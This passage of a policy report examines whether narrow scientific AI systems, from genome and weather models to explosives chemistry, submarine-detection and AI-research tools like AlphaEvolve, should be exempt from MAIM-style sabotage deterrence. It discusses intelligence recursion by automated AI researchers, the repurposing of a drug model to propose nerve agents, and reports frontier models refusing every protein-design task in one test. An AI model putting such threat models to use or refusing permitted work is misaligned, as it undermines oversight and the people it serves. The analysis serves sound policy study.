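In the MAIM paper, Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterring rival powers, because threats can change their intentions. They propose nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous capabilities out of reach, for terrorists and small rogue states, whose behaviour is harder to predict. They discuss AI-designed pathogens under terrorism, and none of their examples of "superweapons" that could give one state sweeping power is biological.

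This division suits biological design models well. A model that could help terrorists is dangerous regardless of who trained it, and the deterring state's own universities may have trained several like it, so sabotage does very little to reduce the terrorist threat. Sabotage is more useful when the danger is that a model could give the rival who controls it decisive power, because it can at least delay that rival.

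If American hackers ruined a Chinese training run for a genome model because they feared that terrorists would misuse it, the terrorists could still use one of the eight Red tools that are already fully open. They could also wait for a similar model from another country, and the United States would not want to attack most of the countries that build them. Few of these tools need a huge datacenter that a rival could find and disable. Zakaria observes that the controls governments use for frontier AI, such as restrictions on chip exports, often miss biological tools.

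Governments also have less need to threaten one another over this hazard. An epidemic that terrorists started with a Chinese model could kill people in China as easily as in America, so each government has its own reasons to keep such models away from terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage in biology, because a pathogen can spread long before anyone develops a cure. They conclude that states should restrict access to AI systems that can engineer biological weapons, through measures they compare to export controls and the screening of DNA orders.

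### Biosecurity rules for exempt models

Governments impose most biosecurity rules on laboratories and companies in their own territory, so a model can be subject to these rules and still be exempt from foreign sabotage. A vaccine factory, for example, must admit its own country's inspectors but has no reason to expect a foreign missile attack in peacetime.

There are many rules to apply. In August 2026 RAND published a roadmap of nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), the measures would protect the biological tools and datasets behind some of today's medical advances and make it harder to get the materials for a weapon. RAND also presents public health preparedness as a form of deterrence, presumably because an attacker has less to gain from a disease that hospitals and vaccines can quickly contain.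 Unlike MAIM, this kind of deterrence doesn't threaten anyone's AI projects.

States could limit the exemption to models with agreed safeguards, which would give developers another reason to adopt them. Data exclusion might be a good first condition, since an inspector can examine a training dataset before anyone knows what the model can do. But if a model lost its protection whenever a safeguard was missing, a rival could use any lapse in a university's paperwork as a pretext for an attack. The university's own government could deal with the lapse by fining the university or ordering it to withdraw the model. If that government refused to act, other states could impose sanctions. Sabotage would probably add little to these measures, except against a model so dangerous that its release alone could be a catastrophe.

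### Where the two hazards overlap

Nonproliferation and deterrence are harder to separate when a government wants the weapon for itself. The laboratory bottleneck gives little protection in that case, because a state can hire trained virologists and build secure laboratories. It can also collect its own data on pathogens and make its own DNA, so data exclusion, managed access and order screening would barely slow it down. A secret state programme would violate the Biological Weapons Convention, but a government that started one would already have accepted that.

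Even so, a biological weapons programme may not give a state the decisive power that MAIM is meant to prevent. A contagious disease could spread back to the country that released it, and it would not stop the victim's nuclear forces from retaliating. However, a state that had secretly vaccinated its own population would have less to fear from the disease, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave room in their list of superweapons for "unknown unknowns". Still, a rival that discovered a weapons programme would be alarmed by all of it, including the pathogens and production facilities, and would be unlikely to single out the model. An exemption could therefore lapse on evidence of a weapons programme, but not merely because a model might be useful to one.

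That evidence would be hard to find, because defensive work can look much like weapons work. The National Academies recommend that the US Department of Defense fund AI design tools for vaccines and other countermeasures. A Chinese intelligence analyst who saw a Pentagon laboratory training a model on dangerous viruses might suspect the start of a weapons programme, whatever the laboratory's stated purpose. Military projects like this are probably the worst candidates for an exemption without inspection, even when they are purely defensive.

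The other overlap concerns the release of models. The MAIM paper counts expert-level virology among the critical capabilities, which suggests a red line against releasing models that have it. This line would have to be enforced differently from the one against an intelligence recursion. A recursion would take place inside datacenters over some period, so a rival that noticed it in time could interrupt it. Publishing a file of weights takes a few minutes, so a deterring state would have to either act beforehand, based on a guess about the developer's plans, or threaten to punish the release afterwards.

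Punishment is the more workable threat, and it need not involve attacking anyone's computers. A government would seldom gain from letting a developer publish such a model, because its own population would be exposed too. A release would therefore more likely come from carelessness than from a bid for power. Sanctions on a state that failed to control its developers would fit that offence better than an attack on its genome research.

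A red line on release would also leave most biological research unaffected. A laboratory could train a genome model and use it under managed access, with full protection from sabotage. Only unrestricted publication of a model above a set level of danger would cross the line, and states would still have to agree on that level. The line would come too late for the eight Red tools that are already public, so it could apply only to their successors.

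## Could weather, materials or other scientific models threaten a rival state?

Governments worry about biological design models mainly because terrorists could misuse them. The concern with other scientific models is closer to the one behind a deterrence regime, that a state might gain a large advantage over its rivals. A model could provide that advantage by strengthening the state's armed forces or speeding up its work on AI.

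### Weather forecasts in war

Governments have treated the weather as a military secret. The BBC stopped broadcasting forecasts when the Second World War began in 1939 and did not resume until May 1945. According to the Met Office's *VE Day and the weather*, a forecast of clear skies overnight would have helped Germany plan a bombing raid. Britain got weather reports from occupied Europe by breaking German codes. Allied ships were keeping radio silence and could no longer send observations, so the navy sent out two armed weather ships to replace them. U-boats sank both, killing 83 people.

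American censorship was somewhat looser. Geelhart's *Censoring the Weather During World War II* describes how newspapers could print routine forecasts only for areas near their own city and could not mention sky conditions. Wartime secrecy also hurt friendly countries. Early in the war, American forecasters lost the British, Canadian and ship reports they relied on, and Time magazine described their forecasts as seriously handicapped.

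These governments hid observations and forecasts rather than forecasting methods. AI weather models still need recent measurements as a starting point, so a state that wanted to deny a rival good forecasts could withhold its own data instead of sabotaging the rival's model.

Several Western agencies cut off Russia's access to weather data after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Levinson reports in *West curbs Russia's access to weather data* that EUMETSAT, which runs Europe's weather satellites, suspended the licences of its Russian users. Weapons experts said wind measurements could help an attacker release chemicals or germs without harming its own troops. But the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts said its own cutoff followed the spirit of the sanctions and had nothing to do with how Russia used the data.

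The effect may have been small, since many datasets are public. Interfax's *Quality of weather forecasts in Russia hasn't changed* (2022) quotes the head of Russia's weather agency as saying that forecasts would hardly suffer because the agency was using mainly Russian satellites instead, though an official in that position had a strong incentive to say so.

Armed forces value weather forecasts. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-59, Weather Operations* (2025) describes weather operations as offering "rapid and potentially decisive advantages". Its main cautionary example is the failed 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran, when helicopter pilots flew into suspended dust that nobody had warned them about. Planners had kept weather staff out of the rehearsals, and intelligence officers with little weather training gave the briefings. A better weather model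 would not have helped much, because the weather staff's knowledge never reached the pilots.

Militaries use AI forecasts, but the practice is fairly new. Air Force Times' *Air Force using AI to improve weather models for military planning* (2022) reports that the US Air Force was using AI to predict weather where it had no ground sensors. In *USAF Weather Perspective*, Greene (2024) described AI adoption in Air Force weather work as "still in its infancy". Reim's *AI Weather Forecaster WindBorne Wins U.S. Navy, Air Force Contracts* reports that both services have since hired WindBorne, a company that combines an AI model with its own weather balloons.

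No state is likely to keep this advantage to itself. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) describes how the US government built a forecasting system by further training Google DeepMind's GraphCast on government data. An air force could do the same. In the same month, China's weather agency released its own open-source model, as WMO's *Meteorological AI science model "Fengyuan" of CMA released* (2025) reports. The evidence that forecasts help armies is strong, but there is little reason to think that an AI weather model could give one power dominance over another.

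### Explosives, nuclear materials and poisons

Chemists at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, have adapted a common type of drug-discovery model to explosives. In *Generative Chemical Language Models for Energetic Materials Discovery*, Salij, Ullberg and colleagues (2026) first trained models on a large body of general chemistry written as text, then on a small, curated set of energetic materials, the class that includes explosives. This approach suits fields with little data because the models learn the rules of chemistry from the larger dataset. An inspector who saw only the first stage of training could not tell whether a model was meant for drugs or explosives.

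*Active Learning for Generalizable Detonation Performance Prediction of Energetic Materials* (2026) describes a model that predicts how well a compound would detonate. The team started from more than 70 billion candidate molecules made of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen. The model accounts for over 98 percent of the variation in detonation performance. The team describes the resulting database as the largest public one of potential explosives of this kind. Because it is public, a rival's chemists could use it too.

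Neither result gives anyone a much better bomb. Chemists still have to make each compound and check that it is stable enough to store and handle. The possible gain is also limited. CL-20, an explosive that American chemists first made in the 1980s, is usually rated about 20 percent more powerful than HMX, which dates from the 1940s. Another improvement of that size would help missile designers, since a smaller warhead leaves more room for fuel, but it would not upset the balance between nuclear powers.

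The threat from using materials models in nuclear weapons work is mostly hypothetical. The main obstacle for a state that wants its first nuclear weapon is getting enriched uranium or plutonium, and a materials model cannot produce either, though it might help find a stronger alloy for the fast-spinning centrifuges that enrich uranium. A state that already has nuclear weapons could use a model of how plutonium ages to gain confidence in its old warheads without testing them, but this would change little for its rivals.

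Toxic chemicals have received the most attention, largely because of one experiment. In 2021 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, were preparing a talk for a Swiss conference on science and arms control. They had a model that proposed drug molecules, guided by a scoring system that penalized predicted toxicity. They changed the scoring to reward toxicity. In under six hours the system generated tens of thousands of candidates, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules that it predicted to be even more toxic. They published the result in 2022 as a warning and withheld the operational details.

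The experiment showed how easily someone could redirect a drug-discovery model. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, points out that nobody made or tested the new molecules, so the experiment did not show that they were as toxic as predicted. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022) add in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* that chemists already know how to make traditional nerve agents, so using those would be easier than developing a new one. One of these researchers, Cédric Invernizzi, also co-wrote the paper on the experiment, so the caution does not come only from sceptics.

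The danger could still grow. Scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, reviewed the subject in March. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that AI tools could reduce the expertise and time needed to design toxic chemicals. It also warns that automated laboratories may reduce the need for practical skill and change the signs that inspectors look for.

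For a deterrence regime, though, a new nerve agent matters less than it might seem, because a slightly deadlier poison would give one nuclear power little advantage over another. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 member states, also bans toxic chemicals as weapons, including new ones. As with biology, the greater worry is terrorism, and sabotaging one country's models would do little to prevent it.

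### The list of possible superweapons

The MAIM paper's list of AI-enabled superweapons provides a stronger argument against exempting narrow systems. Hendrycks and colleagues divide these weapons by their effect on nuclear deterrence. Some could let a state subdue its rivals in many situations while leaving them able to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Their examples are a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, exotic devices that produce an electromagnetic pulse, and next-generation drones. Others could undermine a rival's ability to retaliate, for example by revealing where its submarines and mobile missile launchers are.

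Hendrycks and colleagues do not say how general the AI behind each weapon would have to be, so the middle column of the table is an inference from the kind of work involved.

| Possible superweapon | Could narrow AI be enough? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberweapon against all critical infrastructure | Probably not, since it must handle many kinds of software | Real attacks, but none on this scale |
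| Exotic electromagnetic pulse devices | Possibly, through physics simulation | Little beyond the suggestion |
| Next-generation drones | Yes, with vision and flight control | Strong for usefulness, weak for dominance |
| "Transparent ocean" that exposes submarines | Yes, with sonar and sensor analysis | Disputed |
| Locating mobile missile launchers | Yes, with image analysis | Plausible in principle |
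| "Fog of war machine" that generates deceptions | Probably not | Speculative |
| Missile defence that prevents retaliation | Possibly, through tracking and guidance | Weak |

Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States spent heavily on missile defence during the Cold War, through its Strategic Defense Initiative, and found an impermeable shield unfeasible. Better tracking would help a defender today, but it would not provide enough interceptors to stop a large attack.

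The threat to mobile launchers is easier to imagine. These are trucks that carry nuclear missiles and survive by moving and hiding. An image-recognition model could search satellite pictures for them much faster than human analysts. But the launchers keep moving, so an attacker would need fresh images of all of them at nearly the same time, which depends more on satellites than on the model.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that sensing models that help locate nuclear weapons could be dangerous before they work well. If a nuclear power thinks its weapons are becoming easier to find, it may put them on higher alert and take ambiguous warnings more seriously. A sensing model could therefore make accidental war more likely even if it could never support a successful first strike.

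### Could AI make the ocean transparent?

Ballistic missile submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to destroy in a surprise attack, and an attacker who cannot find them has to expect retaliation. Of the items on the list, a transparent ocean is also the closest to ordinary science, because oceanographers and submarine hunters both want to know what is happening underwater.

Submarine hunters rely heavily on passive sonar, which means listening for the sounds a submarine makes. Modern submarines are very quiet, so their noise is hard to distinguish from that of waves, ships and whales. A model can learn to pick out patterns in sonar recordings that a human operator would miss. It can also combine the recordings with measurements of water temperature and salinity, which affect how sound travels.

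In 2025 a Chinese helicopter institute published a study of a system that combines data in this way. The system located the target in about 95 percent of cases, but only in computer simulations, according to DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025). Paul Schmitt, who is affiliated with the US Naval War College, told DW that AI could make submarine hunting more successful, but that a fully integrated system currently seemed an optimistic goal.

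Even if the system's 95 percent success rate held at sea, most of its alarms could still be false. Suppose a navy divides a stretch of ocean into 10,000 patches, one of which contains a submarine. If the system also raises a false alarm in 1 percent of the empty patches, it will produce about 100 false alarms, and any given alarm will have less than a 1 percent chance of being real. The navy would have to send aircraft or ships to check every alarm.

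A disarming attack would also have to find every submarine. If eight were at sea and the attacker had an independent 95 percent chance of locating each one, the chance of locating all eight would be

0.95^8 ≈ 0.66

The attacker would face a one-in-three chance that at least one submarine survived, carrying around 20 nuclear missiles. No sane government would take that risk, although it might worry about a rival that came that close to being able to destroy all its submarines.

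Experts disagree about how far detection will improve. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020) describes an Australian study that looked 30 years ahead and judged that missile submarines were likely to lose their advantages. David Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering in London, argued in 2025 that the ocean was already becoming transparent to machines. *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, by Graham and Singer, reports that China is building a five-layer network of sensors from the seabed to space.

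The most recent detailed study, Sanchez's *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026), is more reassuring. It examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only the use of AI to process passive sonar offered a real improvement in detection. Sanchez considers that improvement evolutionary rather than revolutionary, and thinks it highly unlikely that a threat to missile submarines will materialize in the coming decades. This study seems the better guide because it assesses the technologies one by one, whereas the more alarming forecasts rely more on the general direction of progress. Still, forecasts over decades deserve some suspicion, whether reassuring or alarming.

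An exemption for ocean science would still need care. *Fluid Foundations*, a paper on submarines and nuclear stability, says that civilian aims such as understanding climate change increasingly drive advances in ocean sensing. A climate institute's model of ocean temperature could help a navy predict where its sonar will work best. The model could not find a submarine by itself, because that takes live data from sensors in the right places, so a rival would have more reason to worry about a military sensor network.

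### Narrow tools that speed up AI

A weather model that helps an air force does not bring superintelligence closer, but some technical tools do, at least slightly, by making AI training cheaper or AI chips better.

The best-documented example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025. A user gives it a program to improve and an automatic test that scores each version. Gemini language models propose changes, the system runs and scores the results, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. So AlphaEvolve can find improvements only where a computer can measure success.

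AlphaEvolve's first results came from Google's own computing. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that a new method of assigning jobs to machines recovered an average of 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a TPU, Google's AI chip. It sped up a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, by 23 percent. This kernel multiplies matrices during Gemini's training, and the change cut total training time by 1 percent.

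The last two figures show why such gains are limited. If a 23 percent faster kernel saved only 1 percent of the training time, it must have accounted for about 5 percent of that time to begin with. Even an infinitely fast version could not have saved more than that. For comparison, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls threefold each year. At that rate, a saving of 1 percent is worth

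ln(1 / 0.99) / ln(3) ≈ 0.009 years

or a little over three days of ordinary progress. It would take about 110 such savings to equal one year's worth.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by 2026 the tool had become a regular part of designing the next generation of TPUs. In two days it found better rules for managing a chip's short-term memory, a task that had previously taken people months. It also doubled the training speed of a large model at Klarna, a payments company. Google's own gain for Gemini was far smaller, perhaps because its engineers had already removed most of the waste from their training runs. Google's competitors can benefit as well, since any Google Cloud customer has been able to use AlphaEvolve since July, according to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (2025).

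Other tools automate a single part of this work. *MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents from Google that write kernels for TPUs. An engineer can guide the agents step by step or let them write, measure and revise a kernel in a fully automated loop. Google has made the code public.

The record of AI in chip layout is more disputed. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described in *Nature* a system, later named AlphaChip, that places the large blocks of a chip one at a time. It receives a score based on estimates of wire length and crowding, and learns which placements score well. They reported that in under six hours it could produce layouts as good as or better than those of human engineers.

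Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California San Diego tried to reproduce the method and published their assessment in 2023. They found that an older optimization technique and a commercial design tool generally did better. The Google team replied that Kahng's group had skipped the step in which the system learns from earlier chips and had used far less computing power. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, alleged that the original paper left out important details. *Nature* reviewed the paper and let it stand, with an addendum.

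Google has used AlphaChip in several generations of TPUs, so its layouts are good enough to manufacture, though this doesn't show that they are much better than what commercial tools would have produced. The dispute over AlphaChip is fairly reassuring for a rival state whichever side is right, because it is about which of several workable methods is best.

Materials science could matter more for chips, but more slowly. A materials model might propose a better insulator for a transistor. The manufacturer would then have to deposit it in a layer a few atoms thick, fit it into a process with hundreds of steps, and make sure it lasted for years. Software can help at other points too. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve made chip-printing simulations several times faster at Substrate, an American company developing new chipmaking equipment, and made Schrödinger's models of the forces between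 atoms about four times faster to train and use. Such gains could be especially valuable to a country that cannot buy the best chipmaking machines and has to develop its own.

### Why an AI researcher is the hardest narrow system to exempt

Suppose a company built a system that did only AI research. It would propose new training methods, write the code, run experiments and decide what to try next. It might be unable to answer questions about weather, law or medicine, so its subject matter would be as narrow as a protein model's.

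A protein model produces proteins, whereas a narrow system for AI research could produce a general-purpose model, and then a better version of itself. In most sciences, a tool's narrowness limits the harm it can do, but a tool for AI research can build something broader. The system would probably also be less narrow than it looked, since AI research requires programming, mathematics and the ability to read papers, all of which are useful elsewhere.

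Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate an intelligence recursion with this kind of system. They imagine an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. They calculate that even a tenfold speedup of the whole process would compress a decade of AI development into a year. The AI would only need to be good at AI research.

AlphaEvolve falls short of a recursion because people still choose the problem and write the test. MaxKernel's automated mode needs less human help, but only for one small task. Developers could combine such tools, however. Systems that write kernels, design chips and plan experiments might each look harmless enough to exempt, yet together they could do most of an AI laboratory's work.

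### Which systems would matter most to a rival?

A system is more strategically important if it could give one state a large advantage, if there is good evidence that it would work, and if rivals could not easily match it. The ranking below leaves out biology. It also leaves out systems such as armed drones, which nobody would propose to exempt as science.

1. **Systems that could do AI research without people.** They could lead to every other capability on the list of superweapons, and the first state to have one might keep its lead. This is the one kind of narrow system that MAIM already threatens.
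2. **Tools that automate parts of AI research, such as AlphaEvolve and MaxKernel.** Their published effects on frontier training are small. They rank this high because developers could turn them into the first kind by gradually removing the remaining human steps.
3. **Models that analyse military sensors to find submarines or mobile launchers.** They would move to the top if the ocean really became transparent, since they would threaten a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. Sanchez's findings are the main reason to put them lower.
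4. **Models for chip layout and semiconductor materials.** They could help a state produce more computing power, but only after years of manufacturing work, and competitors have similar tools.
5. **Chemistry models for explosives and poisons.** The military gains are modest, and a nuclear power can already deter an attack with either.
6. **Weather models.** Forecasts clearly help armies, but the leading powers all have good ones. A state that wants to limit a rival's forecasts in wartime can stop sharing its observations.

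## How far do scientific systems depend on general AI models?

A deterrence regime that spared every weather and protein model could still set science back if scientists relied on the general-purpose models it held back. Scientific systems vary considerably in how much they depend on such models. Many take only their network design from language models. Others start from a language model's weights, and some of the newest are language models that plan research and call narrower programs as needed.

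### Systems trained from scratch

Most weather and protein-structure models start with random weights and learn only from scientific data. GraphCast learned from decades of past weather, and AlphaFold from experimentally determined protein structures. Their training uses no general-purpose model, so there is none to remove to see how performance changes.

*AI for Biologists* (Cai, Kleist and colleagues, 2026) explains that biological foundation models borrow their architecture and much of their terminology from language models. The protein model ESM2, for example, is a transformer whose vocabulary consists of the 20 standard amino acids, so a protein of 300 amino acids becomes 300 tokens. Its developers trained it to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the sequence, much as Google had earlier trained the language model BERT to predict hidden words.

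Biologists can also plan training runs with methods used for language models, such as scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how a model's error falls as developers add parameters and data. *Scaling Laws for Masked-Reconstruction Transformers on Single-Cell Transcriptomics* (2026) applies the idea to measurements of gene activity in individual cells, using only consumer graphics chips. Because these methods are public, biologists could still use them if every frontier AI project stopped.

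Scientific systems increasingly depend on general-purpose models in a less visible way, because these models now help write scientific software. Google Research's *A New Era of Discovery* (2026) describes Empirical Research Assistance, a coding system that helps scientists write expert-level programs. A weather service that built its next model this way would be using a general-purpose model for engineering work, even though the finished weather model would contain none of the general-purpose model's weights.

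### Models adapted from a language model

Cell2Sentence-Scale (C2S-Scale), from Google and Yale University, is a language model that processes data about individual cells as text. The C2S-Scale team takes measurements of how active each gene is in a cell and writes them as a "cell sentence", a list of gene names in order of activity. The largest version has 27 billion parameters and starts from Gemma 2, according to vandijklab's *C2S-Scale-Gemma-27B model card*. Gemma 2 is an open language model that Google released in 2024.

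*How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* (Azizi and Perozzi, 2025) describes the model's best-known result. Many tumours escape the immune system because their cells display too few of the protein fragments it uses to recognise them. The team wanted a drug that would increase this display only where a weak immune signal was already present. They used the model to simulate the effects of more than 4,000 drugs with and without that signal, and it identified silmitasertib. In laboratory tests on human cells of a type absent from the training data, the drug had no effect alone, but combined with a low dose of interferon, an immune signalling protein, it increased the display by about 50 percent. Smaller versions of the model had failed to distinguish drug effects that depended on the signal from those that did not.

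It is unclear how much of this success came from Gemma. Rizvi, Levine and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling Large Language Models For Next-Generation Single-Cell Analysis* that C2S-Scale surpasses both specialized single-cell models and general-purpose language models. *Towards Applying Large Language Models to Complement Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) more cautiously calls the approach competitive with specialized models and notes that its extra training is expensive. Isolating Gemma's contribution would require training the same network from random weights.

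Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Speaking the Language of Science*, tested how much LOGOS, a model of proteins, drug-like molecules and materials, gained from starting with a general language model's weights. They took a small version of Qwen, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it to design molecules that fit into a pocket on a protein. A standard program then estimated how tightly each molecule would bind (lower scores are better). The molecules scored −6.91 when the network started from random weights and −7.43 when it inherited all of Qwen's. Inheriting only the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers, gave a slightly worse score than random weights, at −6.78. Inheriting both the embedding layer and the deep layers in the middle of the network gave −7.21. The benefit therefore came mostly from the deep layers, which combine information across a sequence,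 and hardly at all from the embedding layer.

The inherited weights helped much less than the right scientific data. When Li and colleagues removed the examples of protein pockets and bound molecules from the training data of a somewhat larger version, its score worsened from −7.64 to −3.57. All these scores are software estimates rather than laboratory measurements, but they suggest that LOGOS would have been only slightly worse without Qwen. *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021) also found that weights trained on language gave a better start than random ones on quite different data, including proteins.

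Li and colleagues also found that mixing more ordinary text into the scientific training made the molecules worse at all three model sizes. Small networks apparently have to lose some skill in chemistry to retain their skill in English. Very large networks may avoid this trade-off. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes a general scientific model with about a trillion parameters, which its developers compared with a specialized biology model trained on the same underlying data. The general model scored 78.14 against 2.57 on predicting how brightly proteins fluoresce, and 72.70 against 19.79 on predicting the function of enzymes. But it was also larger than the specialized model, and its developers had rewritten the data in more fluent text, so the gains can't be attributed to general training alone.

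### Agents that plan the work

An agent here is a system in which a language model breaks a goal into steps and carries them out with other software. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) presents Google's Co-Scientist, which consists of several agents that all run on Gemini. A scientist states a research goal in plain English. One agent proposes hypotheses, another reviews them using web searches, a third ranks them through debates that compare two at a time, and a fourth rewrites the best ones. The cycle then repeats. The agents can also call specialized AI models.

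Co-Scientist cannot run without Gemini, so Gottweis and colleagues tested what its arrangement of agents adds to a plain language model. Seven biomedical experts supplied 15 difficult research goals, along with their own best guesses at an answer. Co-Scientist's hypotheses eventually outranked both the experts' guesses and the answers of models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Co-Scientist's own tournament produced this ranking, which is a reason for caution. Experts who judged answers to 11 problems without knowing their origin also preferred Co-Scientist's, but the sample was small. Some of the plain models came fairly close with much less computation.

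Laboratory results are better evidence. Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs that killed leukaemia cells in the laboratory. It also suggested targets for treating liver fibrosis that held up in tests on miniature livers grown from human cells. Its proposed explanation of how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria matched a discovery that a London team had made but not yet published. Experts took part in all three projects. Nature Asia notes that the proposed treatments would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

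*Nature* published the Co-Scientist study in May 2026 alongside one on a similar system from the research organization FutureHouse. Other teams have also presented research agents in 2026:

- Biomni, from Stanford University, splits a biomedical request into steps and assembles the tools for each one without a prepared template. It matched experts' accuracy in less time, according to 张 (2026), in *通用生物医学AI智能体可自主执行科研任务，其表现接近人类专家*, a Chinese newspaper report, although the tests covered only a small part of the field.
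- OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data*, from October 2026, describes agents that searched data from millions of brain cells for leads worth following up.
- Anthropic announced in September that its agents had found an unusual DNA pattern in viruses. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reports that the claim is in dispute.
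- *TianJi* (2026) presents an "AI meteorologist" in which language-model agents debate hypotheses about the physics of the atmosphere and then test them.

An exemption must treat scientific systems built on general AI models differently from weather models. A promise to spare Co-Scientist, which runs on Gemini, would mean little unless it also covered the use of Gemini. The MAIM paper's passage on acceptable use might well allow that use, since it accepts datacenters that serve finished models to the public, but this would not imply that Google could train the next Gemini.

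### Are general models displacing narrow ones?

In *Gemini for Science*, Google executives Kohli and Matias expect general agents, rather than specialized models, to bring about the next era of discovery. But the product they announce uses both. It connects agents to more than 30 life-science databases and tools, including the AlphaFold database and AlphaGenome, a specialized model that predicts what stretches of DNA do.

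A virology test gave an early sign of how much general-purpose models know. In 2025 SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix failed laboratory experiments. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent and outscored 94 percent of the experts on the questions each had answered.

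Models have improved since. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and it scored 52.0 percent, above every expert who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had been the first model to outscore all the experts. In November, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) placed another new model among the leaders on the part of the test that needs no images. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that models get near-perfect scores on most comparable biology tests, so those tests can no longer be used to distinguish the best models.

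These scores measure knowledge, but a person who knows why a cell culture died may still be unable to grow one. Routine laboratory work also involves ambiguous images and conflicting observations, so OpenAI introduced a separate benchmark of 100 everyday tasks in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*. Still, the MAIM paper lists expert-level virology as a critical capability, and general-purpose models come closest to it, whereas a genome model could not read the test questions.

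The virology results show general-purpose models overtaking people at a job no narrow model did, so no narrow model was replaced. If anything, general-purpose models make narrow tools easier to use. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) had 15 frontier models operate protein-design programs such as AlphaFold 3. Seven refused every task because of the possible misuse. The others planned inconsistently but performed well enough to suggest that language models substantially lower the barriers to protein design. An exempt design tool could therefore become more hazardous as the general-purpose models that operate it improve, even if the tool itself doesn't change.

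### Mathematics

In formal mathematics, general-purpose models have replaced specialized ones to a considerable extent. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language, and a computer then checks every step. For several years, the best way to produce such proofs automatically was to train a prover, a model that specializes in Lean. One such prover, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

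In *Numina-Lean-Agent*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave a general coding agent access to Lean and a search engine for theorems. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 without further training. It solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, a famously hard contest for North American undergraduates. The budget was about $50 for most problems and about $1,000 for the hardest. Seed-Prover 1.5, a specially trained prover, solved 11, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026).

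Feedback from the checker made a large difference. *LEAP* (2026) reports that neither Gemini 3.1 Pro nor a specialized prover with 32 billion parameters solved any of the same 12 problems when they had to write complete proofs without feedback, even in 128 attempts. The LEAP agent framework, which can revise its work, solved all 12.

In *ProofGap*, Xie, Hui and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of model directly. They divided the solutions to 3,015 exercises from a classic Russian textbook of mathematical analysis into 26,116 single steps. For each of 280 sampled exercises, each model had eight attempts at one step, with the earlier steps given, and eight at the whole theorem.

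| Model | Type | Steps proved | Theorems proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | General-purpose | 87.9% | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General-purpose | 87.9% | 13.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | General-purpose | 81.1% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | General-purpose | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | General-purpose | 65.0% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-7B | Specialized | 39.6% | 5.7% |
| Goedel-V2-8B | Specialized | 39.3% | 7.1% |
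| Kimina-Distill-8B | Specialized | 35.7% | 4.3% |

Every general-purpose model beat every prover on single steps, but two of the general-purpose models did no better than the provers on whole theorems. The provers in this comparison are tiny by current standards, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the attempts were too short for the sustained work that solved the Putnam problems.

Other results favour specialization. In *MathAdv* (2026), training for Lean and a search procedure raised one family of models' scores from 1.25 to 16.56 percent, while the general-purpose GPT-5.4 performed only modestly. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) shows that provers with 4 to 32 billion parameters can perform strongly with limited computing power. But according to *Ax-Prover* (2025), specialized models lose the ability to use outside tools and work with people. Since tools and feedback account for so much of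 the recent success, general-purpose models will probably keep their lead.

### Where narrow models still lead

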